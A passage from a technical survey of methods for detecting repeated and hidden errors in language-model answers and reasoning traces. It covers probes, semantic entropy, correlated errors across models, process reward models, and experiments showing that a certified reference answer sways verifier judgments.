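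Tan and colleagues counted inconsistent and self-consistent errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, using science questions from SciQ and general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA. Inconsistent errors fell sharply as models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. If a small model makes 400 inconsistent and 100 self-consistent errors, and a larger one makes 100 of each, the self-consistent share rises from 20% to 50%. Althoubi found a similar shift when he switched on a model's reasoning mode.

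The counts don't show whether the same questions stay wrong. A larger model might correct some repeated errors while starting to repeat a wrong answer to other questions. The paper suggests misconceptions in the training data and biases from later training as possible causes, but doesn't test either.

### Which signals survive

To compare the two kinds of error fairly, the researchers built a pair of test sets for each model and dataset. One contained only self-consistent errors and the other only inconsistent ones, with equal numbers of wrong answers and equal numbers of right answers. They then tested four kinds of signal on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters:

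- Token probability is the average log-probability of the tokens in the answer.
- P(True) is the probability that the model assigns to "true" when asked whether its own answer is correct.
- Semantic entropy groups ten samples by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups.
- A probe predicts whether the answer is wrong from the model's activations at the answer's last token.

The table gives the range of AUROCs across the four models and two datasets.

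| Signal | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Among the signals that needed no training, semantic entropy was the best at detecting inconsistent errors and the worst at detecting self-consistent ones. The second result follows almost directly from the definition of a self-consistent error, which requires the samples to agree and so usually makes their entropy zero. If every error scores zero, AUROC can be at most 0.5, and it falls below that when samples disagree on right answers. If they disagreed on 27% of the right answers, the expected AUROC would be 0.36.

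The results for the other signals are more informative, because nobody selected the errors by those scores. Token probability was close to chance for both Qwen models, so these models gave their repeated errors about as much probability as their right answers. P(True) did better on TriviaQA, at 0.68 to 0.75, than on SciQ, at 0.53 to 0.66. Both signals might do somewhat better in a detector that examined only high-consensus answers. It would skip right answers on which samples disagreed, which the test sets seem to include. A model may also give those answers a low probability, which makes them look like errors.

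Probes did best, but they need labeled training data. To train one on self-consistent errors, someone must collect questions with gold labels, resample each wrongly answered question 15 times and keep the errors that repeat. The trained probe can then score a new answer without its gold label, much as RAFS can once experts have labeled a development set.

It is also unclear how far a probe can transfer. Training on one dataset and testing on the other lowered the average AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.81 to 0.75, even though both datasets consist of short factual questions. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) tested a larger change, from competition mathematics to ARC-Challenge, a benchmark of commonsense reasoning. Probes trained on mathematics reached only 0.54 to 0.55 on ARC-Challenge, compared with 0.63 to 0.69 for probes trained on ARC-Challenge itself.

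The same paper shows that activations can reveal an error in a longer trace. Qwen2.5-3B used 30 instead of 7 for the number of days in a week, answered 7,800 instead of 1,820, and rated its confidence 5 out of 5. The probe gave the trace an error score of 0.93. But the example doesn't establish that the model would repeat this mistake, so it doesn't show how well probes detect self-consistent errors in long reasoning.

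Simpler signals from a single output are less reliable. Pandey and colleagues found that response length detected errors with an AUROC of 0.51 on factual questions and 0.68 on grade-school mathematics. These figures cover all errors, including those that vary across samples, so length could do worse on errors that repeat.

### Adding a probe on a second model

Tan and colleagues improved detection by having a second model read the question and the first model's answer. A separate probe reads the second model's activations and produces its own error score. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the scores from the first and second models' probes, the combined score is

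$$s = (1-\lambda)s_1 + \lambda s_2,$$

where a validation set determines the weight $\lambda$. This requires one pass through the second model and no extra samples. On self-consistent errors, it raised the AUROC by 0.01 to 0.08 when training and test questions came from the same dataset, and by 0.05 to 0.10 when they came from different ones.

The second model might help because it makes different mistakes or because it knows more. Comparing four second models as judges of Qwen2.5-7B's answers on SciQ helps separate these explanations. The probe on Qwen2.5-7B itself had an AUROC of 0.825 on this dataset.

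| Second model | Its probe alone | Both probes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.874 | 0.879 |

The results for the large models suggest that knowledge matters most. With Qwen2.5-72B, the best weight was $\lambda = 1$, which ignores the smaller model's activations, even though both models come from the same family. The results for the small models are some evidence that different mistakes also matter, since neither model beat 0.825 alone but both improved the combined score. At each size, the Llama model's advantage was only about 0.01, measured on one test set without a confidence interval. This is weak support for Shukla and colleagues' rule that a verifier must come from another family.

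A probe on the second model alone also needs only the first model's text. It could therefore check a proprietary model whose activations are unavailable, if someone had labeled enough of that model's answers to train the probe.

### Why estimates of shared errors differ

Tan and colleagues tried a second model because different models rarely made the same self-consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models and found that when both were wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 50% to 71% of cases.

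Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, also found high overlap on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice results. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

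These figures have different denominators, so they can differ widely for the same two models. Suppose model A makes 100 errors, all self-consistent. Model B answers 80 of those questions correctly and 20 incorrectly. It gives A's wrong answer to 12 of the 20, and repeats it in every sample for 10 of those 12. Tan and colleagues' measure is then 10 out of 100, or 10%, while Kim and colleagues' is 12 out of 20, or 60%.

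*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) uses a third measure, which divides by all cases in which at least one model is wrong. If B also misses 30 questions that A gets right, the overlap is 12 out of 130, or 9%. This measure is always low for accurate models that fail on different questions. If two models are each wrong on 20% of questions, independently of each other, both are wrong on 4% and at least one is wrong on 36%. Their overlap could not exceed 11%, even if they always gave the same wrong answer when both failed.

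*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports the highest rate of shared wrong answers. On questions that models answered incorrectly, the failing models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. The best single model was right on 90.5%.

| Study | Denominator | Questions | Overlap |
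|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | One model's self-consistent errors | Short factual answers | 9.6% |
| Kim and colleagues | Both models wrong | Multiple choice | 42% and 60% |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | Models that failed on a question | Multiple choice | 87% |
| Tieman and Markou | At least one model wrong | GPQA, four example pairs | 2% to 47% |

The tasks and models also differ. Two models can give the same answer by chance on a four-option question, but rarely on an open-ended one. Llama-3.1-70B is much larger than Qwen2.5-14B and probably answered correctly many questions that the smaller model missed. That would lower the 9.6% figure without making the two models' errors any less similar.

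Tan and colleagues' denominator is the most useful for someone checking a repeated answer with a second model, because it includes questions that the second model gets right. But their 9.6% figure comes from one pair of models and excludes cases where the second model gives the same wrong answer in most but not all samples. Like Ding's counts, it also doesn't measure how often the second model would accept the wrong answer if asked to judge it.

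Choosing a model from another company is a poor safeguard against shared errors. On the larger leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that sharing a developer raised agreement on errors by about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture by about 8. More accurate models agreed more, even after controlling for developer and architecture. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

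Tieman and Markou offer a way to choose a second model without labels. They collected responses to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and measured how much better two models' responses compress together than separately, after adjusting for how often each character appears. Responses from similar models compress better together because they share more patterns. They then compared the models' errors on ten benchmarks, correcting the overlap for chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, overlap fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the least similar. A measure based on the meaning of the responses showed almost no change. After adjusting for accuracy and meaning, more similar pairs still tended to share more errors on all ten benchmarks, but the relationship was statistically clear on only four. The method might help shortlist second models, though even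 the least similar pairs shared more errors than expected by chance.

### Committed failure and persistent uncertainty

Tan and colleagues' tasks involve short answers, but a reasoning trace can contain thousands of tokens. Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, examined when the token probabilities in a trace best predict a wrong answer. At each token, they measured:

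- the entropy of the next-token probabilities
- the gap between the two highest probabilities
- the negative log-probability of the likeliest token
- how many tokens it takes to cover 90% of the probability
- the share of leading candidates with at least 90% of the highest probability

They took the mean and maximum of each signal over the first 128, 256, 400, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, and over the full trace. For each window, they trained a simple classifier on labeled outcomes to predict failure from these ten numbers, and measured its AUPRC on held-out outputs.

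If an early window predicts failure better than the full trace, the paper calls the pattern "committed failure" and the best window the "commitment point". The idea is that the model has already committed to a wrong line of reasoning, so later tokens add noise. If the full trace predicts best, the paper calls the pattern "persistent uncertainty".

The study tested open-weight models with 2 to 122 billion parameters, as well as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It used GSM8K, MATH-500, GPQA Diamond and the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. The main analysis covered 23 combinations of model and benchmark, some split by difficulty, and excluded others where failures were too rare or too hard to predict. Of the 23, 14 showed committed failure and nine showed persistent uncertainty.

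This count overstates the evidence for committed failure. Among the 14 combinations, the early window improved AUPRC by only 0.013 on average (95% interval, 0.005 to 0.020). The clearest cases were Gemini 2.5 Pro on MATH-500, with a gain of 0.060, and Gemma 4 31B on LiveCodeBench, with 0.056. For most of the others, the interval included zero, as it did for GPT-4o on GPQA, where the gain was 0.005.

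Thoria and colleagues report that all 14 gains were positive, as their framework predicts, but this was guaranteed because a positive gain is one of their criteria for classifying a combination as committed failure. Choosing the best of several windows on the same data also tends to exaggerate the gain. Even a real gain might not show commitment, because a hard question could make a model uncertain from the start, and averaging over a long trace could dilute this early signal.

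Committed failure and persistent uncertainty do not necessarily correspond to high and low consensus. The paper suggests that a committed model may repeat its wrong answer, but its categories describe a model's performance on a whole benchmark, while consensus describes a set of answers to one question. A model could commit early to a different mistake in each sample, which would produce low consensus. On the clips problem, for example, one trace might settle on 48 + 24 = 62 while another misreads "half as many" as "twice as many" and gets 144. A model could also hesitate over every step and still reach the same wrong answer each time.

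A small test on GPQA gives no support for equating committed failures with repeated errors. Thoria and colleagues drew 15 samples per question from Gemma 4 31B, which showed weak committed failure, and from two Qwen3.5 models that showed persistent uncertainty. For all three, agreement predicted failure much better than token signals did (AUPRC of about 0.78 versus 0.42). If committed failures were mostly repeated errors, adding token signals to agreement should have helped most for Gemma. Instead, it improved AUPRC by 0.026 for Gemma and by 0.035 and 0.045 for the Qwen models. All three intervals included zero, so this ordering could easily be due to chance.

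Token signals may still help to decide which questions need more samples. Gemma's majority-vote answer was wrong on 20 of 196 questions. None of these errors were among the 30% of questions with the highest single-trace confidence, where about six would be expected by chance. That group has only 59 questions, so its true error rate could still be as high as 5%. For the smaller Qwen model, 2 of 24 errors were among the most confident 30%.

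### Instability and repetition within a trace

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, looked for sudden changes in the next-token probabilities. At each token, they added the entropy of these probabilities to the size of the change since the previous token. The highest sum in the trace was its instability score. Across six models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, this score predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.71 on GSM8K and 0.57 to 0.68 on HotpotQA, which requires models to combine facts from several passages.

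Most of the combined score's performance came from entropy. On 300 GSM8K questions, Llama-3.2-1B's peak entropy had an AUROC of 0.650, against 0.657 for the combined score and 0.511 for changes in probability alone. The score also misses what the researchers call "stable-but-wrong" errors, in which the model shows little uncertainty while reaching a wrong answer. They blame these errors for a reversed result on ReClor, a logical reasoning benchmark, where the AUROC was 0.05. Only about eight of the 300 answers (2.7%) were right, so the exact figure means little. If stable-but-wrong errors are also the ones that repeat, the instability score would fail in the same cases as consensus, but the researchers did not test whether they repeat.

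Sourav and Balwani (2026), in *The Tell-Tale Trace*, studied the text of traces instead of their token probabilities. The models had to decide whether any combination of true and false values could satisfy a logical formula, and a solver program supplied the gold labels. Sourav and Balwani sorted sentences by function, such as planning, checking or backtracking, and used the patterns to flag failing traces. Before the final answer, the detector flagged 80% of the wrong traces from Llama3-8B, 78% from OLMo2-13B and 36% from Llama3-70B.

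The paper does not report false-positive rates, so these figures aren't enough to tell whether the detector is useful. Flagging every trace would catch 100% of errors. Some of the patterns may also reflect each model's writing style. Wrong traces from Llama3-8B returned to recent patterns at an average rate of 0.56, compared with 0.45 for right traces from Qwen3-14B on the same problems. The difference almost disappeared when the comparison used right traces from Llama3-70B instead.

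### Changing the method or the question

A separate experiment by Sourav and Balwani shows more clearly that errors can persist when a model tries again. On formulas with no solution, Llama3-70B often incorrectly reported one. It corrected only 6 of 52 such errors when asked to try again carefully, but 44 when told to split the problem into cases and look for contradictions.

The model could therefore reach the right answer on most of these problems, but it rarely did so by trying again with the same prompt. This supports re-solving a problem by a different method when its answer is flagged as a silent failure. However, the change of method may not explain all of the gain, because the second prompt was also longer and more detailed. Every formula in the comparison was unsolvable, so a prompt that only made the model more willing to answer "no solution" would also have scored well. The researchers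 also needed gold labels to choose which answers to retry.

*Detection Is Not Enough* turns the procedure in a model's trace into a short program, changes a number in the question, and checks whether the program predicts the model's new answer. If it doesn't, the trace is suspect. Of 579 wrong traces testable this way, the check flagged 484 and missed 95 (16%).

The test can still miss a repeated misunderstanding. If a model reads "half as many" as "twice as many" in the clips problem, its procedure gives 48 + 96 = 144. When the number of clips in April changes to 60, the program predicts 180, and a model that repeats the misreading will also answer 180, so the test supports a wrong trace. According to the paper, the test would be less useful for a model with more systematic errors. The test also could not be run on 29% of the questions, because they contained no suitable number to change.

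## Experiments on checking the reasoning step by step

A probe on a second model can catch some wrong answers that repeat across samples, but it returns only a score. A verifier that reads the trace could identify the false step. The four-quadrant rule works only if the verifier can do this even when the samples agree, and without rejecting many sound traces.

### Three kinds of verifier

A process reward model is a language model trained to score each step of a solution. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, treat the score of a step as the probability that it is correct if all earlier steps are. Multiplying the scores then gives the probability that the whole trace is correct. The training solutions stop at their first mistake, so they contain no steps that build on an error. Scores after the first low one are therefore hard to interpret.

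Paying people to mark steps is expensive. A cheaper method is to have a model finish a partial solution several times and use the share of attempts that reach the gold answer as the label. Fadeeva and colleagues used ten attempts per partial solution. This label measures the chance of success, which can differ from whether the step is valid. If a trace for the clips problem gives half of 48 as 22, but the model corrects this in seven of ten continuations, the false step gets a label of 0.7. A step that only restates a hard problem is true but may get a low label. Fadeeva and colleagues therefore train one scorer for the chance of success and another for validity. Training either scorer requires labels, but scoring a new trace does not.

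A language model can also act as a critic without special training. The prompt contains the problem, the numbered trace and a definition of an error. The model returns a verdict, the first false step and a reason. *GPRM* (2026) combines the two approaches in a process reward model that writes an analysis before it labels a step. The analysis checks whether the step is correct, whether it still helps solve the problem, and whether later steps use it correctly. The last check requires the complete trace, which a silent-failure detector already has.

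Symbolic checkers translate the trace into a formal language and let a program test it. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SymDiag*, use Prolog, a logic programming language. Let $P_{i-1}$ be the facts established before step $i$, $C_{i-1}$ the constraints of the problem, and $\varphi_i$ the claim that the step makes. The claim follows if no case satisfies

$$P_{i-1} \wedge C_{i-1} \wedge \neg\varphi_i,$$

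meaning that the facts and constraints cannot hold while the claim is false. Suppose a trace has established that Natalia sold 48 clips in April and 24 in May, and then claims a total of 62. A total of 72 fits the facts and contradicts the claim, so the step fails. The counterexample is also evidence that a reviewer can check independently.

The translation is the weak point, because a sound trace fails if the translator encodes "half as many" as "twice as many". SymDiag makes two translations, one directly from the step and one from a stricter restatement of it. If they conflict, or if a small rewording that fits the text removes the failure, SymDiag attributes the failure to the translation. A trace passes if every step holds in at least one approved translation. These rules reduce false alarms, but they may let real errors through when a translation corrects a faulty step. Every check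 also passes if the trace and both translations contain the same misreading of the question.

Cui and colleagues report that SymDiag detects faulty reasoning better than a language model judge does. Their main test set has 240 manually checked traces, 30 from each of eight datasets in mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge. A trace counts as sound only if its answer is also right, so a checker could score well partly by spotting wrong answers rather than invalid reasoning.

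### ProcessBench and its successors

The standard test for step checking in mathematics has been ProcessBench, which Zheng and colleagues published in 2024. The verifier reads a solution and must either name the earliest wrong step or conclude that every step is correct. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) explains the scoring. If $A_e$ is accuracy on solutions with an error and $A_c$ is accuracy on solutions without one, the score is

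$$F_1 = \frac{2A_eA_c}{A_e+A_c}.$$

A verifier that locates 60% of the errors and clears 90% of the sound solutions scores 0.72, while one that clears everything scores 0. This $F_1$ is not the usual combination of precision and recall, so it doesn't measure what share of a verifier's flags would be correct in use.

Newer scorers have improved results without removing the main weakness. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trains a scorer from a language model's own evaluations. The scorer beat the same kind of model acting as a judge by 8 percentage points on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench and by 14 on the OlympiadBench part, but detecting errors remained harder than recognizing correct solutions. These gains are encouraging for anyone without labels, but *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports a comparison in which a scorer trained on pseudo-labels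 did very badly. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, a 2025 model trained on a large set of marked steps, still had the best overall score in that comparison.

ProcessBench covers only mathematics, and its solutions come from models from 2024 or earlier. It also doesn't test whether knowing the right answer changes a verifier's judgment of the steps. A September 2026 study of physics problems addresses all three gaps.

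### Physics solutions from three frontier models

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) began with the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions. They kept 79 text-only questions that needed several steps of reasoning and had an exact answer, after dropping those that were ill-posed or had more than one defensible answer. Of the 99 questions they examined closely, 16 had a wrong or unphysical answer in the benchmark's key. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered the 79 questions once, in numbered steps, producing 237 traces.

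Each trace needed one label for whether its answer was right and another for which step, if any, first asserted something false. A false statement counted even if the model later corrected it or never used it. Omitting a proof or abandoning an approach did not count. Physicists labeled 174 of the traces. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 labeled all 237 through a structured debate. The lead author then settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label.

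For the traces that both sides labeled, they agreed on whether the answer was right in 95.6% of cases and on whether the trace contained an error in 79.3%. When both named a first false step, they chose the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% expected by chance. In the final labels, 130 traces had a right answer and no error, 24 had a right answer but contained an error, 83 had a wrong answer and contained an error, and none had a wrong answer without an error.

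Eight language models then acted as verifiers. None of them had taken part in the labeling debate, although the lead author had consulted one of them, Fable 5, on about three disputed traces. In the first condition, the verifiers saw the problem and the complete trace but no reference answer. The table gives each model's sensitivity, specificity, and balanced accuracy, which is the average of the first two and is 0.5 for random flagging.

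| Verifier | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.972 | 0.078 | 0.525 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.676 | 0.380 | 0.528 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.343 | 0.736 | 0.540 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.648 | 0.543 | 0.595 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.426 | 0.837 | 0.632 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.389 | 0.899 | 0.644 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.769 | 0.822 | 0.795 |
| Fable 5 | 0.726 | 0.961 | 0.844 |

The mean balanced accuracy was 0.637. DeepSeek V4 Flash caught nearly every error by flagging 94.5% of all traces, so its flags do little to separate flawed traces from sound ones. Only Fable 5 exceeded both the sensitivity (0.7) and the specificity (0.9) of the hypothetical verifier in the earlier worked examples. If 150 of 1,000 traces were flawed, 77% of Fable 5's flags would be correct, compared with 24% for a verifier with the panel's average rates.

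The verifiers were much worse at locating the false step than at detecting that a trace contained one. On average, they flagged a flawed trace and named the right step only 26.1% of the time. Some of the misses reflect doubtful labels, since the figure was 38.2% on the 19 traces where the physicists, the debate and the final label all gave the same step. Wrong locations matter for repair because one of Shukla and colleagues' procedures keeps the steps before the first suspect one and regenerates the rest. About 21% of the verdicts on flawed traces pointed to a step after the true error, and in those cases the procedure would have kept the false step and built on it.

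Yeadon and colleagues also showed the verifiers each trace one step at a time, with the later steps hidden. Shukla and colleagues describe a similar setup, in which their verifier reads the trace up to the step it is scoring. Mean balanced accuracy fell slightly, to 0.614, and exact location fell to 19.6%. A trace counted as flagged if any of its steps was flagged, so longer traces had more chances of a false alarm. The drop could come from this rule or from hiding the later steps.

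### The effect of a trusted answer

The other conditions gave the verifiers the correct answer. In one, the prompt presented it as an unverified candidate. In another, the prompt certified it as correct but stated that a right answer does not imply sound reasoning. In the last, a verifier gave a verdict before seeing the certified answer and could then revise that verdict.

| Reference answer | Mean balanced accuracy | Error located exactly |
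|---|---|---|
| None | 0.637 | 26.1% |
| Unverified | 0.712 | 29.1% |
| Certified | 0.796 | 37.9% |
| Certified after a first verdict | 0.783 | 41.8% |

Certified answers helped the verifiers flag flawed traces with wrong answers, but there is no evidence that they helped the verifiers find errors behind right answers. Certification raised the share of flawed traces that the verifiers flagged by 0.299 when the trace's answer was wrong, and changed it by −0.083 (95% interval, −0.196 to 0.030) when the answer was right. The verifiers could use the certified answer to see that a wrong conclusion was wrong, so the gain need not mean that they checked the reasoning better.

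A program would reach a balanced accuracy of 0.888 on this test if it flagged every trace whose answer differed from the certified one, without reading any of the steps. No verifier scored that high without being given the certified answer. The program would still miss all 24 flawed traces with right answers.

These results compare different traces, so Yeadon and colleagues next kept each trace fixed and changed only the certified answer. They used seven verifiers, leaving out Kimi K3 because it could not run at temperature zero. For 82 traces with a wrong answer, the prompt certified that answer as correct. The verifiers then flagged 65.9 percentage points fewer of these traces than when the prompt certified the true answer (95% interval, 60.2 to 71.1), and 38.9 points fewer than when it gave no answer. Fable 5 flagged 83% of the traces when the prompt gave no answer and 19% when it certified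 the wrong one.

The false certificate also led verifiers to pass traces with errors they could find without it. In 177 cases, a verifier that saw no reference answer had located the exact first false step. Verifiers passed 98 of these traces (55%) when the trace's own wrong answer was certified, but only two when the true answer was certified.

A false certificate could also lead the verifier to report errors in sound traces. When the researchers took 50 sound traces and certified a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question, flagging rose by 0.580. Of the 199 new flags, 165 were on a step inside the reasoning rather than on the conclusion, even though the traces had no labeled error. A detailed reason for a flag is therefore weak evidence that the verifier has found a real fault.

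### Keeping the verifier away from the vote

The experiment suggests that a silent-failure detector should not tell the verifier which answer the samples agreed on or how many agreed. This is an inference, because the experiment did not give its verifiers this count. A verifier told that 16 of 16 samples gave the answer 62, or that 62 is the trusted answer, may become less willing to reject the trace. It would then miss more errors in the high-consensus answers that the silent-failure flag is meant to catch, and its verdict would match the consensus because the consensus had influenced it.

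A vote count would probably have a smaller effect than 0.659, since "16 of 16 samples agree" is a weaker claim than "known to be correct". But an unverified answer also changed the verdicts, so a vote count might too. It is safer to give the step checker only the problem and the trace.

An entailment check tests whether the trace leads to the submitted answer, so it needs both as input. It doesn't need information about whether the answer is popular or correct. A system can run the step check and the entailment check in separate calls and compute consensus elsewhere. It is less clear whether to hide the trace's own conclusion from the step checker as well. The verifiers of complete traces could read that conclusion even when they had no reference answer, and the step-by-step condition that hid it changed too many other things to settle the question.

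### Errors behind right answers

The 24 traces that reach the right answer but contain an error test whether a verifier can detect faulty reasoning when the conclusion is correct. Without a reference answer, the verifiers flagged an average of about 52% of these traces, but also about 34% of the sound ones. Their balanced accuracy on traces with right answers was 0.586, barely better than chance, and certifying the answer as correct raised it only to 0.597.

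Most of these errors had little effect on the argument. In eight traces, the model corrected the false statement or abandoned the line of reasoning that contained it. In seven, the statement concerned something the question hadn't asked about. In another seven, the result did not depend on the faulty calculation, for example because the same wrong factor appeared twice and canceled. Only two of the 24 traces had a substantive failure in the argument for the answer.

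One of the two questions concerned how a mute on the bridge of a violin changes the parameters of a model of the instrument. The language model reasoned that the parameter goes down because an amplitude falls, but the question asked about a resonance frequency, which also happens to fall. The other question asked how many eigenvalues, the characteristic numbers of an equation, lie below 14. The language model wrongly concluded that two of them were equal, but its count was right because both, at about 11.79 and 11.85, are below 14. Two cases are too few to measure how well verifiers detect this kind of failure. The full set of 24 is also uncertain, because the lead author decided the labels for 16 of them.

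In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) had Claude judge 2,000 solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Claude found flawed reasoning in 26.28% of those with right answers. The researchers then ranked the right answers by their average step score from a process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, and discarded the lower half. This removed 65.88% of the flawed solutions, where discarding half at random would remove 50%. About 35% of the lower half was therefore flawed, compared with 18% of the upper half. The score does better than chance, but if a detector flagged the whole lower half, about two-thirds of its flags would be false alarms. The filter also needs gold labels to identify the right answers.

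*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that right answers with invalid reasoning are extremely rare on MATH-500. Its judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared each solution with a reference solution. Yeadon and colleagues' results suggest caution about this method, because a judge that can see a matching answer may pass reasoning it would otherwise flag. The effect may be weaker here because a reference solution contains more than a final answer.

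### Verifiers from another model family

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) provides the main support for Shukla and colleagues' rule that a verifier must belong to another model family. It tested 37 models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek lines, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on nine benchmarks. Each verifier judged whole answers as correct or incorrect.

The researchers measured "verifier gain", the precision of the verifier's acceptances minus the solver's accuracy. It estimates how much accuracy would rise if the solver kept trying until the verifier accepted an answer. Gains were smallest when a model checked its own answers, larger when it checked those of another model in its family, and largest when it checked those of a model from a different family. More accurate models were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or other models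 in their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

Part of this advantage may come from the solvers. Suppose a verifier accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If the solver is right half the time, 80% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 30 percentage points over the solver's accuracy. If the solver is right 90% of the time, 97% of the accepted answers are right, but the gain is only 7 points. When a strong model checks itself, the solver is strong, while its cross-family average includes weaker solvers. A strong solver's wrong answers also tend to be on harder questions, where any verifier is more likely to make mistakes.

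Lu and colleagues also found that, across 108 cross-family pairs, verifiers accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models, which gained almost nothing from checking their own answers, already checked their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% and 73% of their outputs, respectively, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A second check by the same model may therefore repeat one that has already failed.

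Other results suggest that the family name itself matters less. In Liu (2026), *LLMs as a Jury*, the average correlation between errors was 0.68 for repeated samples of one model, 0.52 for different models of one family and 0.47 for models of different families. Most of the improvement comes from using a different model at all. Liu also gives a formula for how often a panel of $M$ models would unanimously give one wrong answer. If $a$ is their average accuracy, $\rho$ the correlation between their errors, and $s$ the probability that a model that errs gives the common wrong answer, the rate is

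$$s^M\prod_{j=0}^{M-1}\frac{(1-a)k+j}{k+j}, \qquad k=\frac{1}{\rho}-1.$$

The product is the probability that all the models are wrong, and $s^M$ is the probability that they then make the same mistake. Four models with an accuracy of 0.5 and $s = 0.8$ would share a wrong answer on 2.6% of questions if their errors were independent. The rate rises to 10.7% at a correlation of 0.47, 11.6% at 0.52 and 14.5% at 0.68. This calculation probably understates the benefit of using a different model family, because related models may also have a higher $s$.

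How often models share a wrong answer varies by subject. Liu's panel of four models from different developers gave the same wrong answer on 0.4% of MATH-500 problems, 3.0% of GPQA questions and 14.3% of questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge with up to ten options. On GPQA, some shared errors came from every model applying a textbook convention where it didn't fit, such as reporting a quantity in its usual unit. Like Ding's counts, these figures cover answers, not judgments of steps.

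Yeadon and colleagues could compare two verifiers on traces from their own family and from others. Gemini 3.1 Pro checked its own traces, and Fable 5 checked those of Claude Opus 4.7. Neither verifier showed a significant difference, and both differences reversed direction when the prompt certified the answer. The test could detect only differences of about 0.2 or more, so a moderate bias remains possible. The best and worst verifiers differed by 0.319 in balanced accuracy, which suggests choosing a verifier for competence before family. A capable model whose solutions differ from those of the model being checked would be better still.

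### Scoring the same answers both ways

The most common way to combine consensus with verification is a weighted vote, in which each trace counts in proportion to its verifier score. Suppose three traces for the clips problem give the answer 62 and score 0.2 each, while two give 72 and score 0.9 each. A plain vote returns 62, but the weighted vote returns 72, by 1.8 to 0.6.

Fadeeva and colleagues compared the two methods on answers from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as the verifier. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science, common sense and logic, and the estimated computation per problem in trillions of operations.

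| Method | Samples | Accuracy | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | 5 | 53.0% | 9 |
| Weighted vote | 5 | 54.5% | 52 |
| Plain vote | 25 | 56.2% | 45 |
| Weighted vote | 25 | 59.4% | 253 |

The verifier raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points with 5 samples and by 3.2 with 25. It was much larger than the model it checked, so running it took a lot of computation. A plain vote among 25 samples was more accurate than a weighted vote among 5 and used slightly less computation. The verifier can still improve accuracy, though, once extra samples stop helping.

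The verifier worked badly without a vote. Fadeeva and colleagues used the step scores to guide a search that kept only the highest-scoring partial traces and returned the best one. Its average accuracy was 46.0%, lower than the 47.9% of a single unguided sample. Taking a vote among the kept traces raised accuracy to 57.0%. Selecting strongly for high scores tends to favor traces that the verifier has overrated, and on benchmarks unlike the verifier's training data, a wider search made the results worse. The paper's best method reached 63.1% by accepting steps at random, with probabilities based on their scores, and then taking a plain vote.

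Liu compared consensus with four trained verifiers, each choosing from the same 12 answers generated by Qwen3-235B. Two of the verifiers are process reward models, one scores complete solutions, and one writes a critique.

| Method of choosing | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | 95.2% | 36.7% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 92.8% | 33.3% | 29.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 94.6% | 50.0% | 32.3% |
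| AceMath-72B-RM (complete solutions) | 95.6% | 56.7% | 30.3% |
| ThinkPRM-14B (critique) | 93.6% | 33.3% | 26.8% |
| Vote among four different models | 96.6% | 56.7% | 35.9% |
| Best possible choice | 98.6% | 56.7% | 53.0% |

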